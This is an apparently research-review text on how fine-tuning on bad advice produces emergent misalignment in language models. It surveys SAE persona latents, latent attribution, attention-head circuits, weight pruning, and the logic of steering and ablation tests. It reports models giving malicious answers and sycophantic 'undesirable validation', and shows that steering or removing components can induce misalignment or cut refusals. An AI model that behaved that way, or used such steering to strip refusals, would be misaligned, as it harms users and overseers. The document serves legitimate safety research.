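A rise in one latent and a fall in another can move the activations the same way along a single direction. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to study the 1,000 latents that weakened most during training on bad advice, and tested them by adding them back to the misaligned models.

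Restoring the latent whose activation had fallen most worked best. Dupré la Tour called it the assistant persona latent. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%, while the other latents that reduced misalignment all increased incoherence. In web text, the assistant persona latent responds to explanatory, instructional writing. In chats, it is the most active latent on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering toward it makes answers clear and practical, and steering away makes them whimsical. Many of the other latents that restored alignment respond to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text.

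Suppressing these latents in the original model was much less effective. Many that could realign a misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign an aligned one, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents could do both. Dupré la Tour concluded that some features, such as the toxic persona, are drivers that produce misalignment, while others are protective. Protective features inhibit misalignment, but their absence is not enough to cause it.

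The asymmetry may instead arise because many latents support the assistant persona, and the others compensate when a researcher suppresses one of them. The original model could then be robust without any sharp division between drivers and protective features. Suppressing the whole group at once would help decide between the two explanations. Steering can also push a latent above its original level, so repairing the model this way does not prove that the latent's fall caused the misalignment.

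Either way, a dictionary has an advantage over the coarse view because it shows the two changes as separate entries from the start, and each suggests its own remedy. Nadaf had to remove the assistant component from the persona subspace to show that prevention did not depend on that component.

### From changed latents to causal ones

Ranking latents by how much they change can select ones that have nothing to do with the behavior. It also requires two closely related models, one with the problem and one without. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular answer, using only one model.

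Let h be the activation at one token of the prompt, f the direction of a latent, and h̄ the average activation over many prompts. Let L be the loss on a given answer, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. To measure the latent's contribution, replace the score h·f with its average value h̄·f and see how much the loss rises:

ΔL = L(h + (h̄·f − h·f)f) − L(h)

A positive ΔL means that the latent had been making the answer more likely. Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive for two million of them. But a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near h by a straight line. If g is the gradient of L at h, then for a small change ε

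L(h + ε) ≈ L(h) + g·ε

Here ε = (h̄·f − h·f)f. Substituting it gives the attribution:

ΔL ≈ −(g·f) × ((h − h̄)·f)

The gradient g is the same for every latent, so the model does not need to run again for each one. Once g is computed, each attribution takes only two dot products and a multiplication.

Suppose the average activation is h̄ = (0.5, 0.25). For the earlier activation h = (2, 1) and direction f = (0.6, 0.8), h − h̄ is (1.5, 0.75), so the latent's score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 above average. If the gradient of the loss on a misaligned answer is g = (−0.2, −0.6), then g·f = −0.12 − 0.48 = −0.6, and the attribution is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Returning the latent to its average would therefore raise the loss by about 0.9, which cuts the answer's probability to roughly 41% of its former value.

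Suppose the model sometimes gives an aligned answer to the same prompt, with gradient (0.5, 0). Then g·f = 0.3 and the attribution is −0.45, so the latent makes this answer less likely. The difference between the two attributions, 1.35, measures how much more the latent contributes to the misaligned answer than to the aligned one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

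Attribution finds more causal latents because its score, g·f, depends on both the gradient and the activation. A latent that is far above its average still scores zero if the answer's probability does not depend on it, whereas ranking by activation difference would put it near the top. Ranking by gradient alone would select latents that could produce the answer but are not active on the prompt. Comparing two answers to one prompt also cancels much of what the answers have in common.

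The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot between h·f and its average. On a plateau, for instance, the gradient is close to zero even if a larger step would change the loss sharply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used attribution only to choose candidates, which they then tested by steering.

The first test used a model trained on inaccurate health information and 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Both results held in a second test, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, a behavior called undesirable validation.

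The same latent had the largest effect in both tests. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and its closest vocabulary tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the provocative latent. Malice toward people and excessive agreement with them seem like different problems, so a researcher who built a separate average direction for each might not notice that one latent can increase both. The latent may be a common cause of both behaviors in ordinary use, or it may push any answer toward extremes when a researcher turns it up.

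### Do other models show the same pattern?

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, tried a similar method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training them on bad medical advice. They computed the average shift in activations at the last token before the answer and looked for SAE latents with similar directions. Among the 200 closest in each model, they found latents for villains, sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak characters.

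They highlighted ten latents in each model. In Llama, the latents' cosine similarities with the average shift ranged from 0.079 to 0.134. None closely matches the shift, which fits the idea that the shift is a blend. But if the ten directions were perpendicular, they would together account for only about 11% of the shift's squared length. Removing all ten at one layer reduced misalignment considerably in both models but did not eliminate it.

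Arditi and Chen also noticed that Llama's ten latents rose less when they trained the model on good data than on bad data, but still rose. Some of the rise with bad data may therefore come from fine-tuning on medical text in general. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for this by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers from the same domain. They covered medicine, law and security in four open models.

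Only 7 to 27% of the latents shifted at all, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. The feature view depends on this kind of sparsity. But most of the 200 latents with the largest increases and decreases had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things such as the layout of a conversation or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions and selected about 30 plausible candidates per model for steering.

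| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused EM | Strongest latent | Highest misalignment from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% |

The best latent in Gemma 3 caused more misalignment than fine-tuning, which produced at most 35% in that model. Across all four models, though, only 20% of the selected latents worked, and a latent's rank by size of shift did not predict its effect. Attribution is meant to fix this weakness.

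Steering with the selected latents produced misalignment far more often than steering with random ones. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same pool of 200. The best coherent misalignment rate of a random latent averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the selected ones. This is a demanding control, because the random latents had also shifted during fine-tuning. It shows that the latents' labels help identify which ones cause misalignment. But people chose the candidates by reading these automatically generated labels, so they would have missed a causal latent whose label looked innocent.

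The open models also support the idea of several kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, steering toward each of the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilization, respectively. Steering toward the top latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 caused a lot of misalignment, but steering away from them failed to realign the misaligned models across domains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that steering away from a latent works best when its mechanism matches the one driving the particular fine-tune.

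Restoring weakened latents also reduced misalignment here. Restoring one for polite uncertainty lowered the rate from 27.50% to 1.25% in the medical version of Gemma 2, and restoring one for statements about the assistant's role lowered it from 22.92% to 1.67% in Llama.

### Is a latent more than a direction?

A defender of the coarse view can reply that steering with a latent is itself a one-direction intervention, so the success of the toxic persona latent is equally good evidence that one direction can control misalignment. Latent attribution supports this reply even more clearly, because its formula treats each latent as the projection h·f and ignores the part of the SAE that determines when a latent is active. It uses the dictionary only as a list of directions.

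The SAE's list of features is still useful because it can include candidates that researchers hadn't thought of. To compute an average difference, they must first decide what to contrast. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with an SAE than with simpler methods. But this only shows that SAEs help researchers find candidates, which would be true even if a single direction explained the whole behavior change.

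Splitting a direction into named parts doesn't show that each part affects behavior. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits a refusal direction into latents for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness, apology and the opening word of a refusal. Only the opening-word latent was tested causally, and it accounted for the effect. The others may only reflect how refusals sound.

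Evidence for many features has to come from interventions on several of them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide some. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice and selected 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in the first model and reduce it in the second. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a latent that had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty at each token of the answer is

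max(0, z(new) − z(original))²

where z(new) is the latent's strength in the model during training and z(original) its strength in the untouched model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the latent. For latents that had fallen, the subtraction goes the other way.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the same 20 latents in six training domains and reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, with only a 4% relative loss in performance. Penalizing random latents, or those with the largest shifts, worked less well or not at all. Penalizing more of the causal latents reduced misalignment further, as one would expect if several contribute.

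This is good evidence that a set of latents has a larger effect than any small part of it. It doesn't show that 20 latents are better than a low-rank subspace, because Nadaf prevented misalignment completely with at most four directions per layer. The two experiments used different models, and Nadaf removed the directions at three layers, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu discouraged movement at one layer.

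### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE can describe a change only in terms of the features it has learned. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures this limit for the refusal direction in a Gemma model. An SAE trained on the base model reconstructed the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and further training on chat data raised this to 0.98. The square of the cosine similarity is the fraction of the refusal direction's squared length that lies along the reconstruction, so the fraction missed fell from about 26% to about 4%.

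Wang and colleagues also used an SAE trained on a base model. This suited their hypothesis, since fine-tuning cannot have created a latent learned from pretraining text. But it also prevented their method from finding any new features that fine-tuning did create. They expect this problem to grow with longer fine-tuning, and name crosscoders as a possible alternative because these learn from the base and fine-tuned models at once.

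Smaller dictionaries can miss much more. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* captured only half of the variation in the activations. It had latents for refusal but none for confabulation, the invention of false answers, though the model may still have a signal for it that the SAE missed.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when they froze all the layers above the penalized one, so its return did not depend on changes to those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the activation at the penalized layer with the original model's while the model was generating its answer. The cause was therefore already present at that layer, in a form that the 20 latents on their list did not cover.

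A new search of the same dictionary found more latents that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing these along with the original set kept misalignment lower, but did not show how many more there might be. At least part of the problem, then, was that the original selection from the dictionary was incomplete. A longer search can improve the selection, but anything outside the dictionary would need a different method.

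Even a complete list of features would describe the model's state at one layer without showing how the training changes produced it. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how their latents interact with one another, and with the model's inputs and outputs, may require circuit-level work.

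## The case for circuits and weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a persona direction and a list of latents both describe the model's activations. Two fine-tuned models could show the same shift along the same direction for different reasons. An MLP might have learned to write the direction in one model, while an attention head in the other might have begun copying it from an earlier token. A circuit explanation would distinguish them because it identifies the components that write the direction, the inputs they respond to, and the later components that convert it into output text.

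*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play in three stages. The model gathers clues about the character it should play, combines them into a stable intention, and then expresses that intention in words. Fine-tuning could change any of these stages, and a direction measured at one layer might look much the same whichever one changed.

### What a head writes and what it triggers

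Because the residual stream is a sum, its score along any direction v is a sum too:

hₙ·v = h₀·v + a₁·v + m₁·v + … + aₙ·v + mₙ·v

An attention module's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so each head gets its own term. A model scores each next token by comparing the final residual stream with a vector for that token. If v is the vector for a refusal word minus the vector for an ordinary answer, each term gives one component's direct effect on the choice between them. This method, direct logit attribution, takes little compute because a single run of the model yields every term.

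Splitting the refusal score into each component's direct contribution can also mislead, because it leaves out how components affect one another. Suppose an early head adds 0.1 to the score and three later heads add 1 each, for a total of 3.1. The early head seems to supply only 3% of the score. But if the later heads respond to its output and would add only 0.5 each without it, removing the early head lowers the score to 1.5, a drop of about half.

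Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found an arrangement of this kind in Qwen3-8B by comparing politically sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones. One head in layer 17 contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. It ranked 149th of 1,152 heads in a first set of 24 prompt pairs and 292nd in a larger set of 120, so anyone choosing heads by rank would have ignored it.

Frank tested ten attention heads, one at a time, by replacing each head's output on a sensitive prompt with its output on a harmless prompt, and then doing the reverse. The head in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect. Frank calls this head a gate and uses the term "amplifiers" for the later heads that strengthen the signal. The gate attends to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position. Removing the gate reduced the direct contributions of five of the six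 later heads that Frank examined. Other heads acted as gates in Phi-4-mini, where removing the gate weakened three of five later heads, and in Gemma-2-2B, where it weakened two of three.

But the gate's total effect is far smaller than in the invented example. Frank took the model's answer to each harmless prompt and measured how much less likely that answer was after the paired sensitive prompt. Replacing the gate's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the harmless one closed 1.1% of that gap, and the reverse swap produced 0.3% of it. These effects are tiny, but too consistent across the 120 pairs to be noise. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of 120 political prompts in ordinary use, so the internal signal toward refusal usually does not lead to one.

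Frank tested actual refusals of harmful requests in Phi-4-mini, with people scoring 33 answers per condition. The intact model refused all 33 requests. It still refused 32 without its gate, but only 8 after Frank removed ten heads spread across several layers. The term "gate" therefore overstates how much a single head controls refusal. The finding about method is better supported. Ranking heads by their direct effect on the output favored those in the deepest layers and missed one that several later heads partly depend on.

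### Three heads in three misaligned models

Frank studied finished models rather than the change that training made. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied the change itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, using rank-32 LoRA each time. They then looked for the attention heads that push each model toward misalignment:

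1. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the activations on 50 misaligned answers and on 50 aligned answers to the same prompts. The difference gave a misalignment direction v at every layer.
2. They chose layer 23 of 36 as the place to measure, because fine-tuning had moved the activations there toward v by a large and consistent amount.
3. They ran the original model on the 50 prompts and gave a single head the output it had in the fine-tuned model, leaving the rest of the computation to the original model.
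4. They measured how much this changed the cosine similarity between v and the activation h at the last token of the prompt.

The score of head H is therefore

R(H) = cos(h with H from the fine-tuned model, v) − cos(h in the original model, v)

This method, which Haseeb and Tahir adapted from *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, partly avoids the problem with direct attribution. The layers between the head and layer 23 respond to the new output, so the score includes the head's influence on them. But those layers belong to the original model, so if fine-tuning had created a new amplifier, a gate that works through it would still score low.

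Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads below layer 23, the expected number common to all three would be below 0.001. A stricter comparison draws only from the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, because every leading head lies in those layers, just below the point of measurement, where few later layers can dilute its effect. The expected overlap is then still only 0.014. The agreement is not luck, but it could come from the common starting model rather than from misalignment.

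To test whether the heads affect behavior, Haseeb and Tahir had each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads, at every token, with those the original model computed on the same text. For comparison, they repeated this with ten random sets of five heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the top five.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced (average) |
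|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, interfering with the selected heads reduced misalignment more than interfering with any of the ten random sets, without making the answers less coherent. The random sets are a good control for depth because they rule out the possibility that interfering with any five heads in these layers would have the same effect.

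The evidence for the medical model is weak, though. The test used nine prompts with 16 answers each, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points, so the true advantage could be close to zero. The intervals for finance and sports start at 31.9 and 19.7 points, so the evidence for those models is much stronger, at least for these nine prompts.

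Misalignment also remained in every model. A separate check on ten other prompts suggests that the five heads account for only part of it. Fine-tuning had raised each model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones by about 0.29, measured as a difference in average log-probability per token. Setting the five heads to zero reduced this preference by 0.066 in the medical model, 0.148 in the finance model and 0.110 in the sports model, which is between 23% and 50% of the increase. The rest may pass through MLPs or through heads at or above layer 23, none of which Haseeb and Tahir searched.

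More seriously, the search depends on a coarse direction. It can find only heads that move the model along the average difference between two sets of answers. The medical model wrote both sets, so the direction may partly reflect that model's style. If the direction mixes villainy with sarcasm, the list will mix heads that produce villainy with heads that produce sarcasm. Haseeb and Tahir's circuit therefore extends the one-direction account more than it challenges it. The circuit shows where part of the shift comes from, but any mistake in choosing the direction carries over to it.

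### Same heads, same function?

A component can appear in a task's circuit because nearly every task depends on it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. They removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all the tasks. When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, including a head that mostly attends to the start-of-text marker.

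Li and Subramani got much more task-specific circuits from individual MLP neurons, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons varied between examples of the same task. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and MLPs. So someone who prefers circuits still has to choose a grain, and neither grain gave a circuit that was both specific to a task and stable across its examples.

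This is a reason to doubt that three shared heads amount to a shared mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir responded by moving the outputs of those heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They kept the text of the answers fixed and measured the preference for the misaligned answer. In the finance model, this preference was 0.013 with its own head outputs, −0.107 with the original model's, and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical model's outputs therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or 58%.

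Across the six pairings, the average share restored ranged from 59% to 119% when calculated prompt by prompt. A value above 100% means the borrowed heads had a larger effect than the model's own. Every transfer moved the preference in the expected direction on every prompt they could score, but the amount varied from 2% to 273%.

The heads' ability to replace one another is better evidence of a shared function than their shared position is, because heads that did unrelated things in the three models would probably not be interchangeable. The evidence would be stronger still if heads from a harmless fine-tune failed the same test. Haseeb and Tahir did apply the five-head replacement to a model trained on good medical advice, and its preference barely moved, from −0.151 to −0.147. That makes it less likely that the replacement simply shifts every model toward aligned answers. But the transfers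 used fixed answers, so they do not show that the heads are interchangeable when the models write freely.

### The heads that carry a change may not contain it

A head's output can change even if its weights stay the same, because earlier layers may send it different inputs. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not separate changes in a head's weights from changes in its inputs. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this distinction on a different behavior, the tendency to abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B."

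In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%, so these heads carry the behavior. Gupta and colleagues then took models with chat and safety training and replaced the main heads' query and output weights with those of the base model. Query weights determine what a head looks for, and output weights determine what it writes. The models followed hints about as often as before, so the difference between the base and trained models is not in those weights.

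In two training pipelines, a final stage of reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to hints, and part of this difference lay in how the models direct their attention. Gupta and colleagues ran the models from before and after this stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer with a head that attends to the hinted option. The swap moved each model's sensitivity 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level. In their first control, some random sets of layers in one pipeline had as large an effect, but those sets included the layer with an important later head. With that layer excluded, none of 20 new random sets in either pipeline moved sensitivity even 30% of the way.

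This is one of the clearest cases of a circuit explaining what a stage of training changed, because it identifies a set of layers and the operation within them that differs. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also supports explaining fine-tuning through circuits. In three mathematical tasks, fine-tuning changed a circuit's connections two to three times as much as its components. But a single direction also accounts well for how models give in to hints. When Gupta and colleagues added one at one layer of a base model, the model gave in on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the supervised fine-tuned version.

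*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) uses the model's cache to study how such a change gets from earlier layers and tokens to the answer. For every token, attention computes a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which they copy from it. The model stores both in the cache to avoid recomputing them. Loos and Eberle had the original model generate text while reading the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. If the original model then misbehaves, the cause must lie in how the fine-tuned model processed the earlier text.

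A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave 7.2% misaligned answers, and the original model gave none. The original model gave 4.8% when it read the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. When the fine-tuned model read the original model's cache instead, most of the misalignment disappeared. By contrast, skills such as extracting data into a fixed format depended mostly on which model was writing the answer. The cache's effect on misalignment was concentrated at a few tokens that appear in every training example, especially the last one before the answer.

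Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA can act like learned steering written into the prompt. That fits the coarse view well, but it also shows where in the text the shift has its effect, which an average over all tokens would hide. They studied models of four to eight billion parameters and found that the models rely less on the cache after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate.

Searching only attention heads could also miss effects carried by the MLP weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training, then counted refusals on sets of 30 harmful prompts. In one pair of models, copying the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In a second pair, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 for MLP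 weights and 5, 0 and 0 for attention weights. Copying more groups of MLP layers sometimes reduced refusals, so knowing which parts matter individually is not enough to predict their combined effect. Frank attributes about 23% of the direct effect in Qwen3-8B to MLPs but does not break that share down further.

### Removing weights before fine-tuning

The finest unit available is the individual weight. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on a small set of them. To score a weight W, they used the loss L on a misaligned answer:

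I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), by the same straight-line approximation used in latent attribution. If W = 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, then I(W) = −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. A weight with a negative score therefore helps produce the misaligned answer.

Orgad and colleagues used 6,000 examples in each of three domains: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one domain and had it answer the prompts from the remaining 1,000. They scored the weights on those answers, kept those with the most negative scores, and discarded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They then set the selected weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned it on the same domain or a different one.

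The candidates made up at most 0.01% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.001 to 0.002% in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Removing them reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three domains, while removing random weights matched for size and for number in each matrix did not.

The results across domains are the most informative, because Orgad and colleagues chose how many weights to remove by looking for the lowest misalignment after fine-tuning on the same domain, which favors the results within a domain. In most cases, removing the weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment that another kind caused. The sets of weights from different domains also overlapped more with one another than with weights for answering trivia questions. These findings suggest that different kinds of harmful data produce broad misbehavior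 partly through the same parameters.

The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on prompts from the training domain, about as strongly as fine-tuned models with all their weights. Pruning therefore separated narrow behavior from broad misalignment more cleanly than Nadaf's training-time projection, which prevented both. But pruning had drawbacks, such as a significant drop in coding ability when Orgad and colleagues removed the extreme-sports weights from the 14-billion-parameter model.

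Pruning before training also worked where Nadaf's edits to the weights after training failed. Those edits may have come too late, after fine-tuning had spread the behavior over many other weights. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle this, and Orgad and colleagues did not show that fine-tuning normally changes the weights they removed. Those weights might instead matter because the weights that do change depend on them.

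Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights stops working altogether. The selected weights also aren't a circuit in the full sense. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.01% of the weights is as many as 800,000 numbers, and the method doesn't identify what they compute or how they connect. It shows that different domains depend on some of the same parameters, but not how fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces malicious behavior through those parameters.

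The number of layers that need pruning depends on the behavior. Orgad and colleagues got the full effect of pruning weights that support refusal by pruning them in only five to seven neighboring layers, such as layers 11 to 15 in Llama. Weights that support harmful answers to harmful requests were more spread out. In Llama, pruning them in half the layers was enough, but pruning them in a quarter was not. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers was not enough.

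## What adding or removing a direction proves

Researchers at all three grains test their explanations in the same way, by adding something to a running model or taking it away. How much such a test proves depends on the claim. There are four claims about a direction that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- The direction can cause the behavior. To test this, add it to a model that lacks the behavior and compare the result with that of other vectors of the same length.
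- Removing the direction stops the behavior. To test this, ablate it in a model that has the behavior and compare the result with that of ablating other directions.
- The direction did cause the behavior in this model. To test this, run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, give the fine-tuned model the original's score along the direction, and see whether the behavior disappears. Then do the reverse. The researcher does not get to choose the dose.
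- The direction is what fine-tuning changed. To test this, measure the whole shift in activations, find how much of it lies along the direction, and compare it with the shift from a harmless fine-tune on similar data.

Even if steering a model with a direction produces misalignment, that direction may not be what caused the misalignment in a fine-tuned model.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw similar distinctions using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions by the evidence they need. Correlations are on the bottom rung and the effects of interventions are in the middle. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. If changing an activation induces refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept that the change affects refusal under the tested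 conditions. They do not accept that the researcher has found "the refusal mechanism", or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. They apply the same limit to circuits, because an ablation that changes behavior does not show that the circuit is the only one that could have this effect.

### Two features behind one direction

A small example shows how the four claims differ. Suppose a model has two features with strengths a₁ and a₂, and the behavior occurs when a₁ + a₂ is at least 1. Both strengths are zero in the original model. Fine-tune A raises a₁ by 1.2, which gives the activation (1.2, 0), and fine-tune B raises a₂ by 1.2, which gives (0, 1.2). Both fine-tuned models show the behavior, although the two changes are perpendicular. Real fine-tunes can also produce nearly perpendicular changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports such misalignment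 directions for different training domains.

A researcher who averages the two shifts gets (0.6, 0.6), which points along v = (1, 1)/√2. This direction does well in the usual tests:

- Steering the original model with αv raises a₁ + a₂ by √2α, so the behavior appears once α reaches about 0.71.
- In A, the score along v is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. Ablation subtracts 0.85v = (0.6, 0.6) and leaves (0.6, −0.6). The sum is zero, so the behavior stops.
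- In B, ablation leaves (−0.6, 0.6), and the behavior stops there too.

The direction also passes the test for having caused the behavior. Fine-tuning raised the score along v from 0 to 0.85 in both models. Returning the score to 0 stops the behavior, and raising it to 0.85 in the original model produces the behavior. But v is not the change that fine-tuning made in either model. Its cosine similarity with each model's shift is 0.71, so only half of the shift's squared length lies along v.

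Cross-ablation, which removes one fine-tune's direction from another, shows that A and B made different changes. Removing B's direction, (0, 1), from A leaves (1.2, 0) unchanged, so the behavior continues. If A and B had made the same change, removing B's direction would have repaired A. In real models, cross-ablation can even make the behavior worse. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that ablating one fine-tune's direction raised misalignment in another.

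| Claim, tested in model A | v = (1, 1)/√2 | B's direction, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| It can cause the behavior | True | True |
| Removing it stops the behavior | True | False |
| It did cause the behavior | True | False |
| It is what fine-tuning changed | Half of the shift | False |

Ablating v stops the behavior in A but doesn't undo the fine-tune. It leaves half of the added a₁ in place and cancels it with a value of a₂ that neither the original model nor A had. If a₁ also made the model's tone harsher, the tone might stay harsh after the behavior stops.

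Setting a score to zero can also mislead. Suppose instead that a₂ was already 0.5 in the original model and that fine-tuning raised a₁ from 0 to 0.6. The sum is now 1.1. Ablating (0, 1) lowers it to 0.6 and stops the behavior, and adding enough of (0, 1) to the original model causes the behavior. So (0, 1) passes both standard tests even though fine-tuning did not change a₂. Returning a₂ to its original value of 0.5 changes nothing, which correctly shows that a₂ does not explain the difference between the models.

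### Steering vectors that differ but act alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never single out one vector. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities for the next token, when the activation at some layer is h. For a small step along v,

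o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the entries of h. Now take a nonzero vector w for which Jw = 0. For any number β,

J(v + βw) = Jv + βJw = Jv

To this approximation, steering with v + βw has the same effect on the logits as steering with v. Since β can be any number, infinitely many vectors pass the same steering test. In the two-feature example, the output depends only on a₁ + a₂, so J is the row (1, 1) and w can be (1, −1). The shifts in A and B differ by 1.2w, so adding either shift to the original model has the same effect.

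This argument does not apply to ablation. Ablation removes an amount that depends on h·v, and adding w to v changes that amount. Cross-ablation can therefore distinguish A from B where steering cannot.

The argument also holds only if there is a nonzero w with Jw = 0. A model with 50,000 possible tokens has many more logits than its residual stream has entries, so every direction could affect some logit. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so v and v + βw act alike on every prompt only if Jw is zero on all of them. The proof does not show that such a w exists.

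Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions indirectly, by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions in which they varied noticeably. Depending on the layer, they found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They treated the rest as directions that do not affect the output. But pushing activations along a direction might change the output even if activations rarely vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those that do not affect the output. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, they could not have found more than 200 directions in any model.

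Their behavioral experiments used steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They compared steering with each vector to steering with the same vector plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, and classifiers scored the answers to 100 prompts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which they considered a difference negligible. For sentiment, however, the average over 50 random directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. When they compared types of prompts, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

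They also extracted a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This similarity in effects is impressive only if both vectors changed the trait substantially, since two vectors that do almost nothing will also have similar effects.

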